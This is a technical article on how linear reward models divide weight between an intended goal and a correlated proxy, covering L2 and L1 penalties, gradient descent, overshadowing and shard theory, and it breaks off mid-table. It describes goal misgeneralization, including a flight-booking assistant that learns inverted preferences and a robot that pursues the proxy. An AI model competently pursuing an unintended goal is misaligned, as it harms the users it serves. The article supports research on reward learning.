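# How a linear reward model divides weight between a goal and a proxy that always occur together

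## Two features that training never separates

A linear reward model scores a situation by a weighted sum of its features. A feature is any property of the situation that can be expressed as a number, such as the distance between a robot's gripper and a hot stove, and its weight sets how much the score rises or falls as that number grows. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies this model to a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee over a cluttered table. The features include how upright the cup is and how far the arm is from a laptop and from a person, and the robot has to infer the weights from a human teacher's demonstrations and choices. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) repeats Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's classic defence from 2000 that linear rewards keep the computation feasible and are generally sufficient, since a designer can put any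 nonlinearity into the features.

When two features occur together in every example the model learns from, the examples determine the features' total contribution but not how it is divided between them. If the designer wants only one of the features, the division matters a great deal when one later occurs without the other.

### The coin and the corner

For example, a robot that crosses a room might earn a reward of 1 for picking up a coin. Throughout training, the coin lies in the far corner, so the robot picks up the coin exactly when it reaches the corner. Picking up the coin is the intended feature, or goal (g). Reaching the corner is the proxy feature (p), which accompanies the goal in training but which the designer does not want for itself.

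Each feature reaches the learner as a number. The goal feature has the value s_g when the robot picks up the coin and 0 when it does not; the proxy feature has the value s_p when the robot reaches the corner and 0 when it does not. The numbers s_g and s_p are the scales of the two features, and they can differ for reasons as dull as a choice of units. The learner gives the features weights w_g and w_p. Weight times scale is a feature's contribution, the amount that one occurrence of it adds to the learned reward:

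c_g = w_g s_g and c_p = w_p s_p

In training the two features are perfectly correlated, which means that one is a fixed multiple of the other in every example. Suppose the learner adjusts its weights to minimize the squared difference between the predicted and the actual reward. Episodes in which the robot gets neither coin nor corner contribute no error, because both features are 0 and the model predicts 0 whatever its weights. Each of the n successful episodes contributes the same error, so the total is

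n (w_g s_g + w_p s_p − 1)²

The weights enter this expression only through the sum w_g s_g + w_p s_p. Any pair of weights that makes the sum equal to 1 fits the data perfectly, and these pairs form a straight line in the plane of possible weights. More training of the same kind raises n but doesn't change the line. Replacing squared error with another loss that depends on the weights only through the predicted rewards wouldn't separate these pairs either, because they all predict the same rewards in training.

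When s_g = s_p = 1, the line is w_g + w_p = 1. Here are four points on it, and what a robot maximizing the learned reward at each point would do in a new room with the coin by the door and the far corner empty.

| w_g | w_p | Reward for coin and corner together | In the new room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Fetches the coin and has no reason to visit the corner |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Does both if there is time; if not, takes whichever is cheaper to reach |
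| 0 | 1 | 1 | Goes to the corner and picks up the coin only by accident |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | Goes to the corner and makes a detour to avoid touching the coin |

The last row fits the training data as well as the first, even though it penalizes the coin. In training, the penalty of 1 for the coin always comes with the bonus of 2 for the corner, so together they add 1 to the reward.

A new room of this kind is a separating example, which is a situation where the goal and the proxy do not occur together. One such example in the training data would be enough to determine how the model divides the weight. If the designer let the robot pick up a coin by the door and gave it a reward of 1, w_g s_g would have to equal 1, and only the first row would still fit the data.

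The scales matter when they differ. Suppose the proxy reaches the learner as a larger number, with s_g = 1 and s_p = 3. The line becomes w_g + 3w_p = 1, and the pair (0.25, 0.25) lies on it. The two weights are equal, yet the coin contributes 0.25 and the corner 0.75. Seeing what a model values therefore requires comparing contributions rather than weights. A feature's share is its contribution divided by the total, which is 1 here, so share and contribution are equal. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2012) reports that scales also matter in practice, because a well-known algorithm for learning from an expert's behavior needs the correct scales of the features in advance.

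### Measuring the length of a weight vector

If the data don't determine which point on the line the model learns, something else does, often a preference for small weights. Size can be measured in several ways. The L1 norm of a weight vector is the sum of the absolute weights, the L2 norm is ordinary length (the square root of the summed squares), and the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute weight. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a norm of 1 on all three measures. The even split (0.5, 0.5) has an L1 norm of 1, an L2 norm of about 0.71 and an L-infinity norm of 0.5, while (−1, 2) has norms of 3, about 2.24 and 2. The minimum-norm solution is the vector with the smallest norm that still fits the data, so it depends on the measure. When the two features have equal scales, the even split is the minimum under both L2 and L-infinity. Under L1, all the vectors on the line with no negative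 weight tie for the minimum.

Statistics courses teach that when a regression has two identical columns, the data determine only the sum of their weights. NYU's machine learning slides *Lasso, Ridge, and Elastic Net* (2023) start with a fitted model that has a weight of 4 on its only feature, then add an exact copy of that feature. Every pair of weights that sums to 4 now fits equally well, including (−1, 5). The squared L2 norm is 16 for (4, 0), 10 for (1, 3) and 8 for (2, 2), whereas the L1 norm is 4 for all three.

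A designer can favor small weights explicitly by adding a penalty on one of these norms to the loss. Even without a penalty, an optimizer can tend to reach one particular solution among many that fit equally well. This tendency is called implicit bias.

Hard limits on the weights rule out some ways of dividing weight between the two features but still leave many. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) mentions two common limits: the simplex, which here means non-negative weights that add up to 1, and the L2 ball, which caps the L2 norm. Merker and colleagues use the ball with a cap of 1. In the coin example with equal scales, each of these limits excludes (−1, 2) and keeps exactly the part of the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The robot's learned reward could therefore still put all its weight on the coin or all of it on the corner.

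### Booking flights for Alice

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of a linear reward that goes wrong in this way. An AI assistant learns to book flights for a user, Alice, by watching which flights she picks. It assumes she maximizes a weighted sum of three features: the total cost, the number of stops, and whether any flight is at night. It searches for weights that predict her choices.

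The training data consist of two choices, each among three flights. In the first, Alice chooses a non-stop night flight at a cost of 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop daytime flight at 8. In the second, she chooses a non-stop night flight at 8 over a one-stop night flight at 5 and a one-stop daytime flight at 7. Her true weights on cost, stops and night are (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes paying and flying at night, and strongly dislikes stops. With those weights, the three flights in the first choice score −10, −12 and −13, so the one she chose scores highest.

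The assistant happens to find (1, −5, 2). These weights score the same three flights at 9, 1 and 3, and Alice's pick again comes out on top. They also predict her second choice. But they describe a traveller who likes expensive flights and likes them at night. Offer this assistant a daytime non-stop flight at 4 and a night-time non-stop flight at 9, and it scores them at 4 and 11 and books the second, where Alice's own weights give −4 and −12. (The two flights are a worked illustration; in the test menu of Shah and colleagues the assistant likewise picks the worst flight available.)

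With choices, the weights that fit fill a region instead of a line, because each choice shows only that one flight scored at least as high as another, which is an inequality. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* treats such a region as the proper output of preference fitting, and its procedure returns a polytope (a flat-sided solid) containing every weight vector consistent with the answers so far.

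Alice's ambiguity is also easier to resolve than the robot's. If she gave each of the three flights on the first menu a numerical score, the assistant would have three independent equations in three unknowns and could solve for her weights exactly. Neither scores nor choices help the robot while the coin stays in the corner. Models of human preference commonly assume that the probability of preferring one option to another is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference between their rewards. A person comparing "coin and corner" with "neither" would then prefer the former with a probability that depends only on c_g + c_p, about 73 percent if the sum is 1. The frequency of the answers therefore determines only the sum, and every pair of weights on the line with that sum still fits.

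Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, discuss the reward models that developers use to train language models, and state that nobody can disentangle the effects of two perfectly correlated factors. They add that perfect correlation is unrealistic in practice, which makes the coin example an idealization. Their experiment shows that the problem grows as the correlation rises. They labelled pairs of chatbot responses with a known linear reward, weighted one quarter on truthfulness and three quarters on instruction-following, and trained reward models on the labels without revealing the two scores. As they raised the correlation between the two features in training from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs like those in training fell from 69.3 to 67.6 percent. On pairs where one response was better on one feature and worse on the other, it fell from 64.5 to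 57.8 percent.

Only the conflicting pairs carry information about how the weight is divided, and they become rarer as the correlation between the two features rises. For normally distributed features with correlation ρ, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the frequency of these pairs as 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is half of all pairs at ρ = 0, about 14 percent at ρ = 0.9, and none at ρ = 1.

### A reward to optimize, or a description of an agent

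People use linear reward models for two different purposes, and a claim about the weights can be true for one but not the other.

In the first job, the model is a working part of the system. A learner fits a reward function to demonstrations or preferences, and a planner or reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for behavior that scores highly on it. The coffee-carrying arm and the flight-booking assistant are examples. The usual way of training a chatbot on human feedback is another, although its reward model is a neural network that is linear at most in some hidden set of features. When the model really is linear, its weights are stored numbers that anyone can read, and mathematical results about how an optimizer picks a point on the line apply to them directly.

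The second job is to describe an agent that was trained by reinforcement learning and has no separate reward model inside it, by finding a simple reward that would account for its behavior. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, did this for 108 agents that learned to reach objects in small mazes. The target in a given stage of training always had the same color and shape, a red cross for example, so "red" and "cross" always occurred together, like the coin and the corner. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, ran 100 episodes per pair, and fitted a score to every object so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent goes to one rather than the other. On pairs held back from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often 89.7 percent of the time.

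To estimate how much an agent values crosses in general, they averaged its scores over all cross-shaped objects. This step brings the description close to a linear model, but the 89.7 percent figure does not test it because that figure concerns scores for whole objects. The agent's network also need not contain anything that corresponds to the weights in such a description. A theorem about gradient descent on w_g and w_p applies to these agents only by analogy, and the analogy needs evidence.

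Goal misgeneralization, which can occur in both cases, is the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new situations after training with correct rewards. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish it from failures of ability. A robot that gets stuck behind a chair has failed to generalize without pursuing the wrong goal, while one that steers past every chair to an empty corner has pursued the wrong goal. They studied the problem in trained agents, including some that played the video game CoinRun, and likened it to the known result that an observer cannot always identify a reward function from behavior. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) starts from errors in a fitted reward model and links them to agents that pursue the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues also require that the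 system be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, but not that it represent any goal internally.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize this problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, using a mouse in a maze with a piece of cheese that usually lies in one corner. They call a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so training there never discourages pursuit of the proxy. Their remedy is to make the rare distinguishing mazes, the separating examples, more common in training. This requires that the designer can produce some. In the robot's training, every accessible situation is non-distinguishing, and they concede that other assumptions may be necessary in such cases.

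Views differ on where on the line a learner ends up. One is that it comes to value both features, because a preference for small weights tends to spread weight over features that carry the same information. Another is that one feature gets nearly all the weight, most likely whichever is larger in scale or easier to learn. A third is that the learner can still value the intended goal despite a perfect proxy, for instance if it valued the goal first, so that the goal already predicts most of the reward and leaves little for the proxy to explain. A fourth is that the data do not determine the goal, so a careful system should keep considering every reward function that fits the data and ask a human when their predictions differ.

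## The view that the learner comes to value both

A learner that fits the rewards with the smallest possible weights, measured by the L2 norm, ends up valuing both the coin and the corner. Squaring penalizes one large weight more than two small ones, so two features that always occur together can jointly supply the reward with less total squared weight than either would need alone. This holds for any positive scales, although how much of the reward each feature supplies depends heavily on the scales.

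### The shortest weight vector that fits

The weights that fit the training data form the line w_g s_g + w_p s_p = 1. The minimum-L2-norm solution is the point on this line closest to (0, 0), and the shortest path from a point to a line meets the line at a right angle. Any move along the line keeps w_g s_g + w_p s_p fixed, so a change of d_g in one weight and d_p in the other must satisfy d_g s_g + d_p s_p = 0. That is the condition for the move to be perpendicular to the vector (s_g, s_p). The solution therefore lies in the direction of the scale vector, with w_g = k s_g and w_p = k s_p for some number k. Putting these into the equation of the line gives k(s_g² + s_p²) = 1, so

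w_g = s_g / (s_g² + s_p²) and w_p = s_p / (s_g² + s_p²)

Multiplying each weight by its scale gives the contributions:

c_g = s_g² / (s_g² + s_p²) and c_p = s_p² / (s_g² + s_p²)

Each feature's weight is proportional to its scale, and its share of the predicted reward is proportional to the square of its scale. This is because a feature with larger values gets a larger weight, and the model then multiplies that weight by those larger values.

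| s_g | s_p | w_g | w_p | Coin's share | Corner's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The case in the second row also appears in NYU's slides, where one feature is always double the other and gets double the weight. The slides describe this as spreading weight in proportion to scale, which is correct for the weights but understates the imbalance in how much each feature adds to the reward. The larger feature contributes four times as much as the smaller one, because both its value and its weight are double.

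Neither feature's share of the reward can be zero. If the coin and the corner have scales of 1 and 3 and the corner supplies the whole reward, the weights are (0, 1/3) and the squared norm is about 0.111. If the coin instead supplies a tenth of the reward, its weight rises from 0 to 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the squared norm, and the corner's weight falls from 0.333 to 0.3, which removes about 0.021. A small enough weight on an unused feature always adds less to the squared norm than it removes by lowering the other feature's weight, because the square of a small number is smaller still. The formula also rules out the robot with weights (−1, 2) that avoids touching the coin, because squared scales are never negative.

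Sharing the weight can save little, however. It halves the squared norm when the scales are equal, but cuts it by only a tenth when they are 1 and 3. Extra proxies reduce the goal's share further. When several features always occur together, each one's share is its squared scale divided by the sum of all the squared scales, so a coin with nine proxies of the same scale has a share of 0.1. A designer can count on such a learner to give the goal some value, but perhaps too little to affect what the robot does.

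### A penalty on squared weights

The minimum-norm solution fits the data exactly. Many practitioners instead add a penalty on the squared L2 norm to the squared error and accept a slightly worse fit, a method known as ridge regression. For the coin and the corner, the learner minimizes

(w_g s_g + w_p s_p − 1)² + λ(w_g² + w_p²)

where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. Write C for the total contribution, c_g + c_p. At the minimum the derivative with respect to each weight is zero, which gives

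λ w_g = s_g (1 − C) and λ w_p = s_p (1 − C)

The shortfall 1 − C is the same in both equations, so the weights are again proportional to the scales. Multiplying each equation by its scale and adding the two gives λC = (s_g² + s_p²)(1 − C). Solving for C and then for the two contributions,

c_g = s_g² / (s_g² + s_p² + λ) and c_p = s_p² / (s_g² + s_p² + λ)

With a penalty of 1 and scales of 1 and 3, the coin contributes 1/11 and the corner 9/11. The total shrinks from 1 to 10/11, but the shares are still 0.1 and 0.9. Raising the penalty to 10 reduces the contributions to 1/20 and 9/20 but doesn't change the shares, so a heavier penalty doesn't even out the split. As the penalty λ approaches zero, the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm solution. If the learner sums the error over n successful episodes, λ/n replaces λ, so more episodes of the same kind bring the total closer to 1, again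 without changing the shares.

Kremers (2024), in *Lasso and Ridge, Model and Coefficient stability*, shows the even split on simulated data with 100 observations and 15 features. Ridge regression first gave the leading feature a weight of 0.561. After he added an exact copy of that feature and refitted the model, the original and the copy each had a weight of 0.345. With an L1 penalty, the original had a weight of 0.819 and the copy 0.051. The total ridge weight rose to 0.690, and the formula also predicts an increase. With a penalty of 1, one feature of scale 1 contributes 1/2, but two such features contribute 1/3 each and 2/3 together, because the ridge penalty on a given total is smaller when the weight is split between them.

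*Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) notes that the ridge regression solution is also the most probable set of weights for someone who believed in advance that each weight came from a normal distribution centred on zero. Valuing both features is therefore the best single guess for a learner with no prior reason to favor either, but it is a weak guess. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1 and the features have equal scales, the even split is only about 1.28 times as probable as putting all the weight on the coin.

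### Gradient descent from zero

The case for a split applies both when a designer adds a penalty and when the model is trained by plain gradient descent on squared error with weights that start at zero.

Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. The squared error on a successful episode is (C − 1)². Its derivative is 2(C − 1)s_g with respect to w_g and 2(C − 1)s_p with respect to w_p. With a learning rate η, one step therefore adds 2η(1 − C)s_g to the coin's weight and 2η(1 − C)s_p to the corner's. Both additions share the factor 2η(1 − C), so every step moves the weights along the vector (s_g, s_p). Weights that start at (0, 0) stay on the ray in that direction. This ray crosses the line of perfect fits only at the minimum-L2-norm solution derived above.

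Here are the first steps for scales of 1 and 3 and a learning rate of 0.025.

| Step | w_g | w_p | c_g | c_p | Shortfall 1 − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.675 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.0875 | 0.2625 | 0.0875 | 0.7875 | 0.125 |
| Limit | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The corner contributes nine times as much as the coin after every training step. Stopping early has the same effect as a ridge penalty, leaving the total below 1 and the shares at 0.1 and 0.9. The order of the episodes doesn't affect the direction of the weight vector, because every successful episode changes the weights along the same vector and every failed one, in which both features are 0, leaves them unchanged.

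The argument extends to training sets with many features and many examples. Each update is a linear combination of the examples' feature vectors, so weights that start at zero remain one too. Of all the weight vectors that fit the data perfectly, only the one with the smallest L2 norm is such a combination. This is the best argument for expecting the weight to be split between the goal and the proxy, because it doesn't require an explicit penalty on large weights.

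### Copies and near copies

Zou and Hastie studied both exact copies and features that are only highly correlated. They say that a regression method has a grouping effect if it gives highly correlated features nearly equal weights. Their method, the elastic net, combines an L1 penalty with a squared L2 penalty. They first standardize the features to put them on the same scale.

Two identical features get equal weights when the penalty is strictly convex (its graph curves upward everywhere, like a square) and treats the two weights alike. If a solution gave them different weights, replacing both with their average would lower the penalty without changing the predictions, which depend only on the sum. The unequal weights therefore could not have been the minimum. Zou and Hastie state the result for any strictly convex penalty, but it can fail when the penalty treats the weights differently.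 For example, w_g² + 4w_p² is strictly convex, yet on the line w_g + w_p = 1 it is smallest at (0.8, 0.2).

For near copies they prove a bound. Take two features whose weights have the same sign and whose correlation is ρ. The difference between the weights, divided by the sum of the absolute outcomes in the data, is at most

√(2(1 − ρ)) / λ₂

where λ₂ is the strength of the L2 part of the penalty. With λ₂ = 1 the bound is about 0.45 at a correlation of 0.9, about 0.14 at 0.99, and zero for exact copies. Zhou (2013), in *On grouping effect of elastic net*, shows that the same bound holds when the weights have different signs. An even split between features of equal scale is thus not a quirk of perfect correlation.

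As the penalty λ₂ shrinks toward zero, the bound grows without limit, and the few examples that separate the goal from the proxy determine how the weight is divided between them. Gradient descent may take a long time to reach that division because so few of its updates come from those examples.

Statisticians usually regard the grouping effect as desirable. Zou and Hastie were thinking of data on thousands of genes from fewer than a hundred samples. Genes on the same biological pathway are highly correlated in such data, and a researcher wants to find the whole group. The NYU slides support spreading weight with a simpler example. The average of three independent noisy measurements of one quantity, each with variance 1, has variance 1/3 because the errors partly cancel.

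This reasoning transfers poorly to the robot. Three measurements of one quantity are all evidence about what the statistician wants to know, so it is sensible to give weight to each. The robot's designer wants the coin and does not care about the corner. When the coin is not in the corner, the weight on the corner adds an error to the reward that nothing cancels. The statistical defence of splitting the weight applies only where the designer would accept the proxy as an imperfect sign of what she wants.

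### Weight on a feature that adds no information

A proxy can receive weight even when it adds no information to the other features. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show this for the minimum-norm solution. In their setting, core features fully determine the outcome, and a spurious feature is a weighted sum of the core features. A model with enough varied examples could predict perfectly from the core features alone, but they study the case with fewer examples than features.

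Their smallest example has two core features, z₁ and z₂, an outcome of 2z₁ + 2z₂, and a spurious feature equal to z₁ + a z₂ for some number a. The single training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so the spurious feature is 1 and the outcome is 2. Without the spurious feature, the minimum-norm weights on the core features are (2, 0), with a squared norm of 4. Adding the spurious feature changes the core weights to (1, 0), puts a weight of 1 on the spurious feature, and lowers the squared norm to 2. This matches the case of the coin and the corner at equal scales, except that the reward is 2 instead of 1.

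Khani and Liang also derive the spurious feature's weight in general. Let θ be the vector of true weights that turn the core features into the outcome, and β the vector that turns them into the spurious feature, counting only the directions that the training examples cover. The weight is then

θ·β / (1 + β·β)

where the dot stands for multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up. Treating the coin as the only core feature and the corner as three times the coin gives θ = 1 and β = 3, and the formula returns 3/10, the corner's weight in the table of scales above. The weight is zero only when θ·β is zero. A proxy that is related to the outcome in the training data, in this sense, always gets some.

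Relying on a proxy can sometimes help in their analysis. The one training example contains no information about z₂, so the model without the spurious feature gives z₂ a weight of 0, although the true weight is 2. The model with the spurious feature in effect gives z₂ a weight of a. If a is between 0 and 4, it is closer to 2 than 0 is, and deleting the spurious feature makes predictions worse. The robot doesn't benefit from a proxy in this way, because the coin alone already predicts its reward in every room.

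Removing one of several proxies can also increase the weight on the others. In an example with one useful core feature and two spurious features, all at the same scale, each feature has a weight of 2/3. Removing one spurious feature raises the weight on each of the other two to 1. If a designer removes the corner from the robot's inputs but overlooks that the coin also always lies on a blue tile, the tile's and the coin's shares each rise from a third to a half.

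Khani and Liang then tested whether trained models behave similarly when the theory's assumptions fail. In one experiment, a small neural network classified the left digit in two side-by-side images of handwritten digits. The digits matched in 90 percent of pairs. With 1,000 labelled training examples, a version of the network that also received the right digit's label as input was correct 92.7 percent of the time, against 92.1 percent for the version without the label. On pairs whose digits differed, the version with the label scored 53.4 percent and the version without it scored 64.1 percent. A network that only repeated the label would have got all of those pairs wrong, so the version with the label used both the image and the label.

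They found a similar pattern when a model detected lipstick in photographs of celebrities, with an extra input recording whether the person wore earrings. Among people with earrings but no lipstick, access to the earrings input cut accuracy from 59.1 to 33.3 percent. Their third test, the closest to a linear model, used logistic regression to classify online comments as toxic or not. It was 90.1 percent accurate, but only 74.9 percent of comments stayed correctly classified under every substitution of one identity term, such as "gay" or "Chinese", for another.

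These experiments support the claim that models draw on both a goal and a proxy. They don't test the squared-scale rule, because the correlations were imperfect and Khani and Liang did not measure how the models divided the weight. The gap between the two digit networks narrowed with more training examples, as expected when more examples separate the goal from the proxy. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's later experiment on chatbot reward models is consistent with these results.

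### A light and a tone before food

Psychologists studied the problem of correlated features in animals decades earlier. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that a neutral cue, such as a tone, signals food or a shock. An experimenter can present a tone and a light together before every delivery of food, then present each one alone to see what the animal has learned about it.

Robert Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, proposed a rule for how such associations change. In the form given by Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, the strength V_A of the association with cue A changes on each trial by

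ΔV_A = α_A β (M − V_T)

Here α_A is the salience of the cue, such as the loudness of a tone, and β depends on the food or shock. M is the greatest total strength that the food or shock can support, and V_T is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. Earlier theories compared M with the strength of each cue separately, which would let a light and a tone each reach M. Rescorla and Wagner compared M with V_T, so learning stops once the cues together predict the food.

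The term in brackets is the same for both cues on every trial, so if both start at zero, their strengths grow in the ratio of their saliences. A light with a salience of 0.1 and a tone with a salience of 0.3 end at a quarter and three quarters of M. Each has less than the M it would have reached alone. Psychologists call this loss overshadowing, and Technology Networks' *Robert Rescorla a legacy to learning* explains that the model accounts for it by distributing a fixed amount of associative strength across the cues.

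The Rescorla-Wagner rule has the same form as gradient descent on squared error, with salience corresponding to the square of the scale. One step of gradient descent changes the coin's weight by 2η(1 − C)s_g, and so changes its contribution by 2η(1 − C)s_g². Saliences in the ratio 1 to 3 therefore give shares of 0.25 and 0.75, while scales in the same ratio give 0.1 and 0.9.

Overshadowing shows that animals can learn less about a cue when another accompanies it, but the Rescorla-Wagner rule is not the only explanation for such effects. The psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh argued in 1975 that animals learn little about the poorer predictors because they give them little attention. Pearce and Bouton review evidence for both accounts and conclude that several causes are probably at work. Most of that evidence comes from blocking, a related effect in which the animal learns one cue first. If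 attention shifts during training, a cue's salience changes too, and a formula with fixed saliences cannot predict the final division of weight.

### Shard theory

Shard theory applies a similar idea to goals. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022 as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, defines shards as "contextually activated influences on decision-making" that reinforcement creates. For example, seeing a friend smile activates the brain's reward system. The thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, then become more likely in similar situations.

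David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) extends the account to artificial agents that learn by reinforcement. It describes a baby who gets a lollipop into his mouth. The brain's reward system cannot identify which of the baby's recent computations led to the sugar, so it might strengthen everything that was active in the previous 30 seconds and not before. Computations unrelated to the lollipop gain little strength over time, because they don't reliably precede the next one. Those that track something correlated with getting sugar, such as a red disk in view, get a little stronger each time. Udell predicts that simple agents will "internalize lots of representable-by-them in-distribution proxies for reinforcement as shards". This means they come to pursue many things that accompanied reward in training, if the network can represent them. He contrasts this with the view that an agent will learn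 to value a single proxy, picked more or less at random.

In the minimum-norm solution, as in shard theory, the learner ends up valuing both the goal and the proxy, and the solution adds a formula for how much it values each. But a weight in a linear reward model is constant, while a shard influences behavior only in the situations that activate it, so a robot with shards might pursue coins when it sees a coin and corners when it doesn't. Udell's mechanism also strengthens a proxy that "marginally garners some additional reinforcement", and when the coin always lies in the corner, a robot that already goes to the corner gets no additional reward from also seeking the coin. His argument is therefore strongest for features that are correlated but sometimes occur separately, as in a growing child's varied environment, and weaker for features that always occur together.

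Udell finds the claim hopeful because a designer would only need to make sure that some human values are among the many an agent acquires. He argues that even a small fraction of a powerful agent's effort, spent on those values, would be worth a great deal. He also models the shards of an intelligent agent as negotiating with one another. This is a further assumption, because a linear model that places a 0.1 share of its weight on the coin has no mechanism for negotiation.

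Shard theory was a research program when Udell described it, and he wrote that it would probably not succeed, though he considered its competitors poorly supported too. *Shard theory is it true for humans* (2024), a later critique, finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning but that the theory leaves out top-down influences on learning in the brain. Shard theory offers a plausible mechanism and a prediction for how weight is divided, but the mathematics of the split does not depend on it.

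### What the derivation assumes

The squared-scale rule assumes that the L2 norm is the right measure of the weights' size. With scales of 1 and 3, an L1 penalty would assign the whole reward to the corner feature. Adam, a widely used optimizer that adjusts the step size of each weight separately, does not keep its updates in the direction of the scale vector. Even under the L2 norm, the split depends on the features' units. If an engineer rescales the corner feature from 3 to 1, the training rewards and the set of rewards the model can represent stay the same, but the coin's share rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

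The derivation for gradient descent also assumes that the weights start at zero. Every update moves the weights along the scale vector, so training never removes the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to it. For example, with equal scales, a learner that starts at (1, 0) already predicts every reward, so its weights never change. Small random starting weights change the split only slightly.

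The features also have to stay fixed while the weights change, as they do in a linear model whose inputs an engineer defined by hand. In a neural network, the earlier layers compute the features and training alters those layers too, so s_g and s_p can change along with w_g and w_p. The final shares then depend on how fast each feature grew, which the initial scales don't determine.

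## The view that one feature takes nearly everything

Given the same data, other common training methods can put nearly all the weight on the corner and almost none on the coin. An L1 penalty can do this, and so can gradient descent in a simple layered model whose weights start small. Which feature gets the weight depends on the features' scales and on where training starts. To conclude that it will be the proxy, one must also assume that proxies are usually easier to learn than goals.

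### An L1 penalty

If neither weight is negative, a contribution of c_g takes a weight of c_g / s_g, so the L1 norm is

c_g / s_g + c_p / s_p

With scales of 1 for the coin and 3 for the corner, a unit of reward requires a weight of 1 on the coin or 1/3 on the corner. Moving a tenth of the reward from the corner to the coin adds 0.1 to the L1 norm and removes 0.033, and each further tenth has the same effect. Even a small weight on the coin therefore increases the L1 norm, whereas it would reduce the L2 norm. Making either weight negative also increases the L1 norm, so the minimum is (0, 1/3), with no weight on the coin.

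According to the NYU slides, when features are multiples of each other, an L1 penalty always selects the one with the larger scale and gives the other a weight of zero, however small the difference in scale. If the coin has a scale of 1 and the corner a scale of 1.01, the corner still gets everything, whereas the L2 solution would give the coin a share of 0.495.

Adding an L1 penalty to the squared error gives a method called the lasso, which minimizes

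(w_g s_g + w_p s_p − 1)² + λ(|w_g| + |w_p|)

If the coin has a scale of 1 and the corner a scale of 3, the corner contributes 1 − λ/6, where λ is the strength of the penalty, until its weight reaches zero at λ = 6. The coin gets zero weight at every penalty strength.

Units therefore matter even more here than under L2. *Lasso vs. Ridge*, a set of lecture slides from Introduction to Machine Learning, notes that when features are highly correlated, a change of units can force one of them out of a lasso model. If an engineer rescaled the corner feature from 3 to 0.5, all the weight would move to the coin.

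At equal scales, every split without a negative weight ties. According to Introduction to Machine Learning, the data, the optimization method and settings such as the starting point determine which of these splits the lasso chooses, although people often call the choice arbitrary. For example, a solver might adjust one weight at a time while holding the other fixed, with λ = 0.1 and both weights starting at zero. If it adjusts the coin's weight first, it sets that weight to 0.95, leaving a shortfall of 0.05. Any weight on the corner would then add more to the penalty than it removed from the error, so the solver stops at (0.95, 0). If it adjusts the corner first, it stops at (0, 0.95). If it starts from (0, 0.4) and adjusts the coin first, it stops at (0.55, 0.4).

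Nearly identical features behave much the same way. In the lecture slides' simulation, an outcome depends equally on five features, two of them strongly correlated, and the lasso still drops one of those two early. According to the NYU slides, small changes in the data can drastically shift how weight is divided between correlated features of the same scale. With a near-perfect proxy, retraining such a robot on a slightly different set of episodes could therefore turn it from a coin collector into a corner seeker.

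### Weights that grow in proportion to themselves

A layered model can concentrate weight without any penalty. In a diagonal linear network, each feature passes through its own chain of parameters, whose product is the feature's weight. The prediction is still a weighted sum of the features, but training changes the weights only indirectly, by adjusting the parameters. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, show that if the two parameters in a two-layer chain start with equal magnitude, their magnitudes stay equal. Each weight can then be treated as a square, w_g = u_g² and w_p = u_p².

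Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, each parameter changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss. For the squared error (C − 1)², where C is the total contribution, that gives

du_g/dt = 4(1 − C) s_g u_g

and, because dw_g/dt = 2u_g du_g/dt,

dw_g/dt = 8(1 − C) s_g w_g

The corner's equation is the same with s_p and w_p. Berthier (2025), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, gives the general version for any quadratic loss. In the ordinary linear model a weight's growth doesn't depend on its current size. Here each weight grows like money at compound interest, and the feature's scale sets the interest rate. Writing T for the accumulated value of 8(1 − C) over training, the solution is

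w_g = w_g(0) e^(s_g T) and w_p = w_p(0) e^(s_p T)

If the coin has a scale of 1 and the corner has a scale of 3, the corner's weight grows eightfold each time the coin's weight doubles. If both weights start at 0.001, training goes as follows.

| Growth of the coin's weight | c_g | c_p | Shortfall 1 − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 |
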